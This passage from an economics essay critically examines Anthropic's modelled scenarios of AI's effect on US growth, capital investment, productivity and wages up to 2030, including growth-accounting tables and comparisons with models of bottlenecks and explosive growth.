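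That is a 16-fold improvement in thirteen months, and it makes an 80 percent reach by 2030 look quite possible. But the two percentages measure different things. A freelance project comes with a brief and a clear end, whereas much office work depends on knowing the organization and the people in it. The best model still fell short of the professional standard on nearly six in ten projects.

Frequent users of AI expect rapid progress too. For its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) analyzed survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. They also thought AI could already do more of their work than their occupations' observed exposure indicates. About 30 percent of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers, so the sample is a poor guide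 to the typical office. Asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named judgment and knowledge of the context. People with at least 15 years of experience were especially likely to give these answers and to mention building trust and managing people.

### What people use it for

The starting value for adoption is a rougher estimate. According to the Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues cite, 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025, and those firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. In 23 percent of firms, workers used generative AI in their own tasks. These figures are too high for the model's measure of adoption, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for only a few tasks and only some of the time. The economists therefore set adoption at 0.10, which is a reasonable guess but has not been measured.

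The evidence for 2030 is only indirect, and it is mixed. The economists note that people have taken up language models very quickly, but earlier technologies usually spread much more slowly. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, compared how much people in different American states used Claude in August and November 2025. The states with low use were catching up so fast that use per person could become equal across the country in two to five years. Economically important technologies of the 20th century took around half a century to spread that evenly. The estimate rests on three months of data, and use could become equal across states while remaining low, for example at 0.2 in every state.

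Companies also have to change how they work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews about 58 companies' experience with Claude. The most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. A company can buy access to a model in an afternoon, but needs far longer to decide who is responsible for the model's output and to retrain or move the people involved.

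Anthropic has organized itself around AI, and its adoption is probably close to the upper limit of what a company can achieve today. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the agents that employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. An hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, so this doesn't mean that AI did six-sevenths of the work.

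The same study found that employees can't pay attention to everything their agents produce. Even outside the technical departments, reading all of it would take half the work week. According to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), agents in interactive sessions spent about 80 percent of the time waiting for a person to respond. To reach 60 percent adoption across all affected knowledge work, ordinary companies would have to overcome this problem within about three years or let AI work with much less checking. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to be slow to reduce checking. An 80 percent reach by 2030 is more plausible than 60 percent adoption.

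### How much AI speeds up the work

The starting gains of 0.30 to 0.45 correspond to work that is 35 to 57 percent more productive. Korinek and colleagues base them on field trials and on companies at the forefront of AI use. Anthropic's own estimate from conversations with Claude is 1.6, which corresponds to work that is nearly five times as productive. That estimate leaves out the time people spend checking and reworking the result afterwards, which is a good reason to start from the lower figures.

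The scenarios differ in how much of this gap closes by 2030. In the modest scenario, the gain stays at 0.30, so AI in 2030 is no more helpful on each task than it is today. This looks too cautious given the progress of the past year. In the extreme scenario, the gain rises by 0.10 a year to 0.80, half the estimate from conversations.

Software development may already have passed that level. Engineers at Anthropic made 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to the code) per person as in December 2025, according to the Korean summary. The researchers also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters wrote much more code after they switched, and colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than human code. But the early adopters may already have differed from the other engineers, as the researchers acknowledge. The value of the engineers'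 work also may not have risen as much as the number of commits.

In the extreme scenario, 0.80 is the average gain across everything AI does, from programming to sales and teaching. Programming is unusually favorable to large gains because a computer can test much of the result. When a person has to check the work, the time that takes limits the gain.

### How much AI does by itself

The gain per task is the same whether AI does the work alone or with a worker. The automation share determines how much of the work people lose. Korinek and colleagues base the modest scenario's share of 0.50 on how people use Claude in chat, where about half of use looks like automation. Among companies that connect Claude to their own software, the figure is about three quarters, the same as in the substantial scenario. The extreme scenario's share of 0.90 represents a world where agents account for most AI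 use.

The automated share of Claude chats has not risen steadily. Appel and colleagues classified 41 percent of conversations as automated in January 2025, 49 percent in August and 45 percent in November. More recently, use has shifted toward other products. Anthropic found that people leave more decisions to Claude in Claude Code, its tool for programming and other long tasks, than in its chat and office products. About two thirds of the difference arises because people delegate more when doing the same kinds of work. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products, but one human prompt in Claude Code. As agents spread, the automated share could plausibly rise well above one half.

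However, automation has a broader meaning in these statistics than in the model. A conversation counts as automated if someone asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, even though that person still has to read the result and send it. In the model, an automated instance involves no worker, and the whole payment for it goes to the owners of capital. By the model's definition, the automation share today is probably below 0.50.

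People also seem to stay more involved in better-paid work. Anthropic found that users took 1.53 times as many turns in conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as in those about tasks from the lowest-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. The extreme scenario requires AI to do 43 percent of all knowledge work outright. AI could hardly reach that share without taking over a lot of well-paid work in which people are now closely involved.

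### No new tasks for people

The new-task ratio of zero is the hardest of the extreme values to defend, because new technology has always created work as well as removing it. Korinek and colleagues use estimates by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 and were about half as numerous from 1987 to 2017. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred both numbers from changes in labor's share of income within industries, because nobody counts tasks directly. The modest scenario continues the more recent ratio of 0.5, while the extreme scenario uses zero, the lowest value the model allows.

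The amount of work left depends heavily on how many new tasks replace the automated ones. In the extreme scenario, AI automates 43 percent of knowledge work and no new tasks replace it. If new tasks made up for half of that, as they have in recent history, the net loss would be about 22 percent.

There is a serious argument for a low number. A loom or a spreadsheet could do only the job it was built for, so people did the new work that came with it. AI that can do 80 percent of existing knowledge work could probably do many of the new tasks too. The historical estimates also cover 30 and 40 years, and new kinds of work may take longer to develop than the three and a half years left until 2030. The ratio had already fallen by half before language models existed.

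But the companies that use AI most are already creating new tasks for people. Wilmers and colleagues describe "meta-work" at Anthropic, in which employees build tools to see what their agents are doing and monitor the agents' progress. The Korean summary gives meta-work's share as 22 percent, up from 10 percent. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, connects the study to cognitive systems engineering, which has examined automation in safety-critical systems since the early 1980s. By his account, the field's central finding is that automation changes people's work rather than reducing it, and that some of the resulting work is new.

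Meta-work grew while the use of agents was growing fastest, which is the opposite of what a ratio of zero implies. Anthropic's nurse also has new tasks, since she now checks the AI system's triage and reviews the care plans it proposes. Meta-work is not conclusive evidence against a ratio near zero, because some of it, such as reviewing an agent's draft, would count in the model as part of an augmented task and not as a new one. Agents may also learn to monitor other agents, and the work would then disappear. A ratio of 0.1 or 0.2 would fit the extreme scenario's other assumptions just as well and would be easier to defend.

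### AI that improves itself

In the extreme scenario, AI would have to handle far more kinds of work, do nearly all of it without help, and become more productive at each task. These improvements would have to happen together and within a short time. The gain per task rises more than three times as fast as in the substantial scenario. Anthropic considers recursively self-improving AI a likely condition for the extreme scenario. Such AI does the research needed to build better AI, which can then do that research better still. If people have to do most of the research, their number and speed limit progress. AI that could take over the research would remove much of that limit.

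In the model's equations, research makes workers more productive but doesn't improve AI. Korinek and colleagues write that the gains from self-improvement are in effect "hard-coded" into the gain per task. Anyone who thinks AI will not improve itself by 2030 therefore has to lower the inputs by hand, because the model can run with the extreme values either way. More than one reviewer told Anthropic that it may instead be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

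AI already does part of the work of developing AI. According to the Korean summary, the agents that employees directed in Anthropic's research organization worked 19 hours for every hour of employees' time, about three times the ratio for the whole company. People still choose the goals and review the results, and their attention is the bottleneck, so AI is not yet improving itself without them. But scores on the Remote Labor Index jumped under roughly these conditions. So the extreme values for reach and the gain per task may be possible with researchers still in charge, as long as agents do more and more of the work.

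Self-improvement would do less to speed up adoption. Better AI makes fewer mistakes and needs less supervision, which gives employers a reason to use it more. But a hospital would still have to connect it to patient records, decide who is liable for its errors and persuade staff to rely on it. Anthropic lists self-improving AI and quick adoption as separate conditions for the extreme scenario.

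## Where 15 percent growth comes from

By the start of 2030 in the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of the work that people did before and makes it 2.2 times as productive. With no change in the number of workers or machines, that would raise American GDP by about 13 percent. GDP rises by 32 percent in the scenario because the country also adds an enormous amount of capital, including data centers, power plants, buildings and equipment. The growth figure depends even more on how fast the United States could add this capital than on what AI will be able to do, although most of the debate about the headline concerns AI's abilities.

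### How tasks combine into output

Korinek and colleagues model GDP as the joint product of all the task instances in the economy. Tasks are hard to substitute for one another: a hospital can't make up for missing surgeons by producing more discharge letters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how hard. The economists set it at 0.5, which means that if a task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the others, companies use only about 5 percent more of it relative to the others. The general formula is

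Y = [Σ ω_i^(1/σ) · y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is output, y_i is the amount of task instance i, and ω_i is that instance's share of spending before AI. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes much simpler. If Y and the amount of each task (now x_i) both start at 1, then

Y = 1 / Σ(ω_i / x_i)

Suppose an economy has only two tasks, designing houses and building them, and each accounts for half of spending. If AI doubles the number of designs and the amount of building stays the same, output is 1 / (0.5/2 + 0.5/1), or 1.33 times its original level. If AI produces unlimited designs, output is still only 1 / 0.5, or 2 times its original level, because somebody has to build the houses. Output can rise further only if more building gets done, for example because designers become builders or builders get more machinery.

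The value of 0.5 for σ comes from earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who relied on an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. If σ is 1 or higher, no task is essential, and unlimited designs would mean unlimited output.

### The productivity gain

If AI cuts the cost of some activity by 10 percent, and that activity makes up 5 percent of all costs, the economy saves 0.5 percent. By a result called Hulten's theorem, the gain in TFP is approximately the sum of all such savings. In Anthropic's model, labor accounts for 60 percent of costs, reach times adoption gives the fraction of labor's work that AI performs, and the gain per task is the saving on each instance. So

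TFP gain ≈ labor share × reach × adoption × gain per task

For the substantial scenario, Korinek and colleagues calculate 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. The same calculation for the extreme scenario is 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144. Because these results are in logs, 0.144 corresponds to a gain of 15.5 percent. The exact result in the full model is 13.4 percent.

The exact figure is lower because AI's savings apply to a shrinking part of total spending. With a gain of 0.80, the cost of reviewing a contract falls by 55 percent. At σ = 0.5, companies then order about 50 percent more reviews but still spend a third less on them, so further savings on reviews matter less to the economy. In the substantial scenario, where gains are small, the correction only lowers the figure from 0.032 to 0.029.

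The automation share does not appear in the formula, because the gain per task is the same whether AI works alone or with a person. Automation instead affects GDP through the demand for capital.

Growth is so uneven over time because the formula multiplies reach, adoption and the gain per task, and in the extreme scenario all three rise during 2029. At the start of that year, AI performs 17 percent of task instances with a gain of 0.70, so its contribution to TFP is 0.6 × 0.17 × 0.70, or about 0.07. A year later the contribution is 0.144. AI therefore adds about as much to TFP in 2029 as in all the years before it, which brings TFP growth to 7.3 percent.

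But that is less than half of 15.4 percent. The rest can't come from labor, because employment is falling.

### Why capital accounts for more than TFP

The growth accounting that gave TFP growth on the no-AI path works for the extreme scenario too. Korinek and colleagues don't publish the split, but their results for 2030 are enough to calculate it. Here it is, in logs relative to the no-AI path, with each weight set at the average of the starting and final income shares:

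| | Change | Weight | Contribution to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| TFP | 0.13 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Employment | −0.09 | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Sum | | | 0.29 |

The model's actual GDP gain is 0.28. The small discrepancy arises because the economists measure TFP at 2024 prices, before AI changed them. The proportions are similar in the substantial scenario, where capital contributes 0.054 of a total gain of 0.080.

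Unemployment therefore slows growth in this scenario. People who are looking for work produce nothing, and GDP would be higher if they found jobs sooner. In a normal boom, by contrast, much of the growth comes from putting people without jobs to work.

AI raises the demand for capital for two reasons. A more productive economy needs more of everything, including offices, trucks and machines. Automation also replaces workers with capital, since an AI system that takes over a bookkeeper's work runs on chips in a data center. Based on the paper's simplified equations, if the price of capital stayed the same in the extreme scenario, the first effect would raise companies' demand for capital by 0.24 and the second by 0.41, again in logs. If AI only assisted workers and never replaced them, the TFP gain would be the same, but demand for capital would rise by only 0.24.

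Whether they get this capital depends on the capital supply elasticity, ε, which is the percentage by which the capital stock rises for each 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital. The rental price is the cost of using a dollar's worth of capital for a year. Without AI it is 11.5 cents, of which 6.5 cents is the owner's return and 5 cents covers wear. In the extreme scenario the return rises to 8.3 cents, which raises the rental price by about 0.15 in logs. The economists set ε to 3, so the capital stock rises by three times as much in logs, or 56 percent.

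No data on AI give a value for ε. Korinek and colleagues started from a study by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo of how much more wealth people hold in the long run when returns are higher. Its value is about 6 in the model's units, which Korinek and colleagues halved to 3. They acknowledge that this is still higher than the value implied by five years of saving at historical rates. They chose a high value because much of the capital that does automated knowledge work is computing hardware, which companies can finance on a world market and build in a year or two.

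They also ran the scenarios with other values:

| Capital supply elasticity | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme: GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 21.3 | 32.4 | 37.2 | 43.3 |
| Extreme: capital, percent above the no-AI path | 33.5 | 56.3 | 67.1 | 82.2 |
| Substantial: GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 6.4 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 10.0 |

With the same AI, GDP in the extreme scenario can be 21 to 43 percent above the no-AI path. The effect on average pay is even larger, and it changes sign at ε = 1. The paper gives only the levels for 2030, but if the gain builds up in the same pattern, an ε of 1 would reduce growth in the final year from 15 percent to about 11 percent, and unlimited capital would raise it to about 19 percent.

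### Could the country get that much capital?

The assumption looks much bolder in dollars than as an elasticity. Without AI, the model's capital stock is 3.5 times GDP, or about $117 trillion at the start of 2030. A 56 percent increase would add about $66 trillion, roughly twice annual US GDP.

Americans would have to add nearly all of this $66 trillion in extra capital between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. The economy in the extreme scenario would produce roughly $125 trillion of goods and services in that time, so about half of its output would have to become extra capital, on top of ordinary investment of about a quarter of GDP. Even if Americans invested all of the roughly $12 trillion that AI added to output in those years, they would cover less than a fifth of the $66 trillion.

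The rest would have to come from abroad or from a drastic cut in consumption. Korinek and colleagues say they allow for foreign finance, so they don't need to divide output between consumption and investment. But this also means that ε is the only thing in the equations that ties the extra capital to what people save or to what chip factories and construction companies can deliver.

The economists' argument about computing hardware covers only part of the extra capital. According to the model's equations, about $39 trillion of that capital would be used for automated knowledge work. The other $27 trillion or so would be the ordinary buildings, vehicles and machinery of a larger economy, and companies can't build all of that in a year or two.

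The $39 trillion comes to about $11 trillion a year over three and a half years. That is about 17 times the roughly $650 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned at the start of 2026 to spend on data centers and other capital that year.

But the country would probably need well under $39 trillion of AI hardware. Capital in the model loses 5 percent of its value a year, which is reasonable for a mixture of buildings and machines but far too slow for AI chips. Hardware that loses 20 percent a year has to earn back its cost much faster, so a given amount of income corresponds to less hardware. At that rate, the same automated work would need about $18 trillion of hardware. In the extreme scenario, AI does a task for 45 percent of what a person would cost. If AI turns out to be much cheaper than that, the country would need even less hardware, and more of the growth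 would come from TFP.

Eighteen trillion dollars is near the limit of what very fast investment growth could achieve. If AI investment were $1 trillion in 2026 and doubled every year, it would total about $14 trillion between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, before subtracting hardware that had worn out by then. Investment in 2029 alone would be $8 trillion, about a fifth of GDP.

The $27 trillion of ordinary capital is harder to dismiss. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed made the same point, citing the years it takes to build a power plant. An ε of 1 therefore seems easier to defend for 2030 than an ε of 3, and even an ε of 1 implies almost $40 trillion of extra capital in the model. Someone who accepts all of the extreme scenario's assumptions about AI could still reasonably expect growth closer to 10 percent than to 15.

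### Why faster research adds so little

In Anthropic's model, AI adds almost nothing to productivity by 2030 through faster scientific discovery. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas, meaning all the knowledge that makes workers more productive, is only 0.6 percent above the no-AI path. That accounts for about 0.4 points of the 13.4 percent gain in TFP. People who expect AI to transform the economy often expect it to do so through science, because AI that can do the work of researchers should speed up discoveries and raise productivity everywhere.

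The growth rate of the stock of ideas depends on how much the country spends on research, R, and on how many ideas it already has, A:

growth of ideas = ν × R × A^(−2.86)

where ν is a constant. The negative exponent means that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Its size comes from a study by Bloom and colleagues of how much research past progress has required. Research spending is a given share of GDP, so when GDP is 32 percent higher, research spending is 32 percent higher too.

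A third more research adds little to the stock of ideas at first, because it only raises the stock's growth rate, which is small. Without AI the stock grows by 1.67 percent a year. In the last year of the extreme scenario it grows by 2.02 percent, and in earlier years the difference is smaller. If research spending stayed a third above the no-AI path forever, the stock of ideas would end up about 10 percent larger than without AI, but only after decades.

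Korinek and colleagues describe the result as surprising and their estimate as probably a lower bound. In their model, AI helps research only by making the whole economy richer, so research benefits no more than any other part of the economy. The model leaves out the possibility that AI could take over most of the work in a field of research and multiply the number of researchers there.

However, only a very large correction would change the figures for 2030 much. If AI doubled the growth of ideas from mid-2026 onward, the stock of ideas would be about 6 percent higher by the start of 2030, and GDP would be a little over 5 percent higher. Even this historic scientific boom would add only about a sixth as much to GDP as the rest of the extreme scenario. New discoveries also have to become products before they raise output. The model probably does underestimate AI's effect on research, but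 over so short a period that matters much less than the assumptions about adoption and capital.

### Bottlenecks or an explosion

Charles Jones and Anton Korinek, who helped write the report, have also written papers that point in opposite directions. Jones is known for work on bottlenecks, the tasks that hold back everything else, while Korinek has co-written papers on how AI could cause explosive growth.

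Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, asked what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while the output of all the others stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so at σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti put all knowledge work at a third of GDP and prefer a σ of 0.3, at which infinitely productive knowledge work would raise GDP by only 18 percent. At σ = 0.5, the gain would be 50 percent. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP rises by more than 18 percent with much less capable AI, partly because the other tasks aren't held fixed. Some of the displaced workers take other jobs, and the whole economy gets more capital.

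Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future with a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas make further automation possible. In a version based on the history of American private business since 1950, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

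Even in the fast version, growth in 2030 is less than half that in Anthropic's extreme scenario. One reason is that Jones and Tonetti derive the speed of automation from their model, whereas Anthropic's economists chose it. Another is that Jones and Tonetti assume the country always invests 20 percent of GDP, which rules out anything like $66 trillion in three and a half years.

Jones and Tonetti's evidence has an unusual weak point. They estimated which tasks companies had automated in each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call a "heroic measurement". When they halved its estimates as a check, the historical advantage of machines over people in private business almost disappeared. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to an earlier version of the paper, argues that companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at the tasks that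 hold them back, whereas in the model new ideas help with all tasks according to a fixed pattern. It also objects that the model has no separate category of AI research that could speed itself up, and that the data cover several decades in which machines could not do most knowledge work, so they may be a poor guide to a period when machines can.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, including Korinek, built a model with the kind of feedback that Anthropic's lacks in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation that follows recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity,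 a point at which output in the model becomes infinite. No real economy could reach that point, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

Because the equation for ideas has an exponent of 2.86, growth speeds up by itself only if 1 percent more ideas leads to more than 2.86 percent more research. In Anthropic's model, 1 percent more ideas raises GDP, and therefore research, by slightly less than 1 percent. With AI researchers, the increase in research could be larger, because better software would make each of them more capable and let a company run more of them on the same chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this feedback loop but adds that research also needs computing power for experiments and data for training, and that a shortage of either could slow the loop.

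Automating research may not be enough by itself either. In a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek found that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. Automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone. Anthropic's extreme scenario is far from full automation, since people still do 70 percent of their former work, including all the work on building sites and in warehouses. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links.

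*GATE* (2025), a model by the research organization Epoch AI, calculates investment instead of assuming it. Spending on chips and research makes AI more capable, AI automates more tasks, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. Building capital too quickly costs extra, and users can add limits such as scarce natural resources. This is a better way to model investment than the single elasticity Anthropic's economists used. But it has its own optimistic bias, because it assumes a benevolent planner decides how much to invest. Real investors might hesitate to put up trillions of dollars before knowing whether the AI will work.

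The two camps disagree mostly about what happens after 2030. With the extreme scenario's inputs, lowering σ from 0.5 to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 reduces the TFP gain from 13.4 to about 12.5 percent, and raising σ to 1, where no task is essential, increases the gain to about 16 percent. Bottlenecks become severe once AI is so cheap that almost all remaining costs are for things it can't do, and an economy in which AI costs 45 percent as much as a person is still far from that point. If AI did its 30 percent of the work for free, the TFP gain would be about 49 percent at σ = 0.5 but unlimited at σ = 1.

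### Is 15 percent unprecedented?

Korinek and colleagues call the extreme scenario's growth rate "unprecedented" and write that its economic consequences go well beyond any event in history. Anthropic describes such growth as "faster than anything in economic history", and Axios also reported that the scenario has no precedent.

This is wrong as a statement about growth rates, even for the United States. Real GDP grew by 17.7 percent in 1941, 18.9 percent in 1942 and 17.0 percent in 1943, according to the official national accounts. Each of those rates is higher than growth in the last year of the extreme scenario, which is between 16 and 17 percent measured the same way. The economy also grew by more than 60 percent in total from 1940 to 1943, compared with 40 percent over three and a half years in the extreme scenario.

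Much of the war economy's growth came from putting idle people and machines to work, which an economy can do only once. In 1940 nearly 15 percent of the labor force was unemployed and many factories were running below capacity. The government then ordered enormous quantities of ships, aircraft and weapons, and by 1943 unemployment was below 2 percent. In the extreme scenario, by contrast, unemployment starts at 3.8 percent and triples. The fastest American peacetime growth in the official annual figures, which begin in 1929, also came during a recovery. The economy grew almost 13 percent in 1936 as the country climbed out of the Depression.

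Other countries have grown this fast or faster. Guyana's GDP rose by more than 60 percent in 2022, after the country began pumping oil from large offshore fields. Ireland recorded growth of about 25 percent in 2015, mostly because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there on paper. Neither case is a good guide to growth in an economy of over $30 trillion.

China is a better comparison. Its official growth rate reached about 15 percent in 1984 and 14 percent in 2007. But China started out poor and could adopt technology that richer countries had already developed, whereas the United States would need technology that is new everywhere to grow as fast. China also invested about 40 percent of its GDP in the years around 2007, one of the highest rates any large economy has sustained. In the model, the extreme scenario would require investing about three quarters of GDP.

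## Who would receive the gains

In the extreme scenario, the American economy at the start of 2030 produces about $10.9 trillion a year more than it would have without AI. Almost all of the increase goes to the owners of capital, while workers' total pay is about what it would have been anyway. Pay falls in knowledge occupations but rises steeply in all the others.

### Four measures of workers' pay

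The labor share is only one measure of how workers fare. Total labor income is that share multiplied by GDP, and the average wage is total labor income divided by the number of people with jobs. A group's wage is the average wage for one set of occupations. In the extreme scenario, these four measures move in different directions.

The labor share falls from 60 to 45.2 percent, but GDP is 32.4 percent higher, so total labor income hardly changes (0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60). Korinek and colleagues put it 0.5 percent above the no-AI path. About 8 percent fewer people have jobs, so those who do earn more on average.

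| Start of 2030, percent above or below the no-AI path | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage | 0.7 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| Knowledge workers' wage | 0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| All other workers' wage | 1.1 | 5.9 | 33.6 |
| Total labor income | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Total pay in knowledge occupations | −0.3 | −4.6 | −31.0 |
| Capital income | 3.1 | 18.9 | 81.4 |

Workers as a group do slightly better in the substantial scenario than in the extreme one, although GDP rises only a quarter as much. Even in the substantial scenario, the labor share drops four points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

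In the extreme scenario, knowledge workers who keep their jobs earn about 6 percent less in 2030 than in mid-2026, and other workers earn about 42 percent more. Anthropic writes on the explorer page that knowledge workers' wages fall by more than 10 percent, but this is true only in comparison with the no-AI path, where pay grows by 1.67 percent a year after inflation.

In the model, everyone also starts on the same wage. In reality, knowledge occupations pay more on average, so the extreme scenario would narrow the pay gap between knowledge workers and other workers. The higher pay also means knowledge workers receive more than 62 percent of all pay, so automating the same fraction of their work would take more income from labor than the model shows.

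The official US labor share, about 53 percent in mid-2026, covers the nonfarm business sector and isn't comparable with the model's 60 percent. In the scenario, the labor share falls by about 15 points, from 60 percent to 45.2 percent. Comparing 45.2 percent with the official figure would understate the fall as 8 points.

### Why the labor share falls

When an AI system takes over a bookkeeper's work, the employer stops paying the bookkeeper and pays for software, chips and electricity instead. In the model, all of that spending counts as capital income. In the extreme scenario, AI takes over 27 percent of the work that people used to do (0.30 × 0.90). If AI cost exactly as much as the workers it replaced, the labor share would fall by 27 percent, from 60 to 43.8 percent of income.

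Because AI is cheaper than people, companies spend about a third less on the automated work than before. The savings go into the pay of people whose work the economy still needs, which brings the labor share back up to 49.1 percent.

The labor share then falls again, to 45.2 percent, because capital is scarce. When every company wants data centers, power plants and offices at once, the owners of those assets can charge more, and the rental price of capital ends up 16 percent higher. Companies can't easily use people in place of machines, so they spend a larger share of their money on capital. Korinek and colleagues don't publish this breakdown, but it follows from their equations.

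New tasks for people would raise the labor share substantially. If one appeared for every two that AI automated, as in recent decades, the share would be about 57 percent before any rise in the price of capital, compared with 49.1 percent if none appeared.

Capital income rises by about 81 percent, mostly because the country has more capital. The stock of capital is 56 percent larger, and each unit earns 16 percent more.

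Outside knowledge work, wages rise because workers become scarce. In the model, AI doesn't make a roofer or a care worker more productive, but demand for roofs and care grows as the economy gets richer. Anthropic suggests, for example, that AI could speed up designs and permits for infrastructure, so that more construction projects go ahead and need builders.

With GDP up by 32 percent, employers in these occupations would want about 32 percent more workers at unchanged wages. They get only about 14 percent more, because former knowledge workers take a long time to switch. A 10 percent wage increase reduces the number of workers employers want by only about 5 percent, so wages have to rise by about a third to close the gap. If people could switch occupations at once, both groups would earn the same wage. The large raise also depends on the assumption that AI and robots don't affect these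 occupations.

### Does the average wage have to rise?

In the model, a gain in productivity has to show up either in wages or in the price of capital. As a first approximation,

labor share × rise in wages + capital share × rise in the rental price of capital ≈ TFP gain

If workers receive 60 percent of income and the owners of machines 40 percent, each 1 percent rise in the rental price of machines leaves wages two thirds of a percent lower than they would otherwise be. If the rental price doesn't rise, workers get the whole gain, and new technology can't lower the average wage. This is the standard long-run result in economics, because companies keep adding machines until the return on them is back to normal.

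Three and a half years is too short for that. How much the rental price rises by 2030 depends on ε, the capital supply elasticity, which Korinek and colleagues set to 3. The effect on pay is very different at other values. The last two rows here multiply their income shares by their GDP figures:

| Extreme scenario, capital supply elasticity | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage, percent above the no-AI path | −9.2 | 9.7 | 18.3 | 30.1 |
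| Labor share, percent of income | 41.2 | 45.2 | 46.9 | 49.1 |
| Total labor income, percent above the no-AI path | −17 | 0 | 7 | 17 |
| Capital income, percent above the no-AI path | 78 | 81 | 82 | 82 |

The average wage falls when the elasticity is below about 1.7, a threshold estimated by interpolating between these results. In the substantial scenario, the threshold is about 1.5, and at an elasticity of 1 the average wage is 1.6 percent below the no-AI path.

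Whether total labor income stays the same depends on one uncertain elasticity. With the same AI, it could fall or rise by 17 percent. Capital income is about 80 percent higher in every case, because owners earn either a normal return on a lot of capital or a high return on less. Workers therefore bear nearly all of the risk that the country builds capital too slowly. An elasticity of 1 is easier to defend for 2030 than 3, so a fall in the average wage is at least as plausible as the published rise.

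Slow construction is especially harmful when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. Suppose a company replaces a worker who costs $100 with an AI system that costs $95. The company saves $5, and the other $95 of the worker's pay becomes capital income. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation". If the system cost $20, the company would save $80, and its customers or owners could spend that money on things people still make.

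In one example from the technical report, Korinek and colleagues take reach, adoption and the gain per task from the substantial scenario. They take the automation share, the lack of new tasks and the difficulty of switching occupations from the extreme scenario, and set the elasticity to 1. GDP ends up 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, but total labor income falls by 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP, or about 7 percent of workers' pay. A transfer that kept knowledge workers' income at its no-AI level would use 84 percent of the gain in GDP.

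The economists also derive an approximate condition for AI to raise the average wage. With their values for the labor share and the elasticity of substitution, it is

ε > [ψ × ((1 − ρ)/a − 0.5) − 0.1] / 0.6

where ψ is the automation share, ρ the new-task ratio and a the gain per task. The threshold is 1.3 for the substantial scenario and 2.4 for the so-so example, where AI replaces more people and creates no new work for them. The approximation is too low when AI's effects are very large. For the extreme scenario it gives about 1, compared with about 1.7 in the full model.

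At an elasticity of 1, workers lose 17 percent of their pay in the extreme scenario and 7 percent in the so-so example. But GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent higher, which leaves far more money to compensate them.

### Could the winners compensate the losers?

In trillions of dollars a year, the incomes in the extreme scenario are roughly as follows:

| Start of 2030 | No AI | Extreme | Change |
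|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in knowledge occupations | 12.5 | 8.7 | −3.9 |
| Pay in all other occupations | 7.6 | 11.6 | +4.0 |
| Capital income | 13.4 | 24.3 | +10.9 |
| GDP | 33.5 | 44.4 | +10.9 |

(The changes don't add up exactly because of rounding and a small discrepancy in the published results.)

Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, would make up for the knowledge workers' loss. Their results imply that after handing over this $3.9 trillion, capital owners and other workers would have $32 trillion, about 52 percent more than the $21 trillion they would have without AI. Korinek and colleagues give a lower figure for the remaining gain, more than 20 percent, which seems to subtract the knowledge workers' loss from a GDP gain that already includes it.

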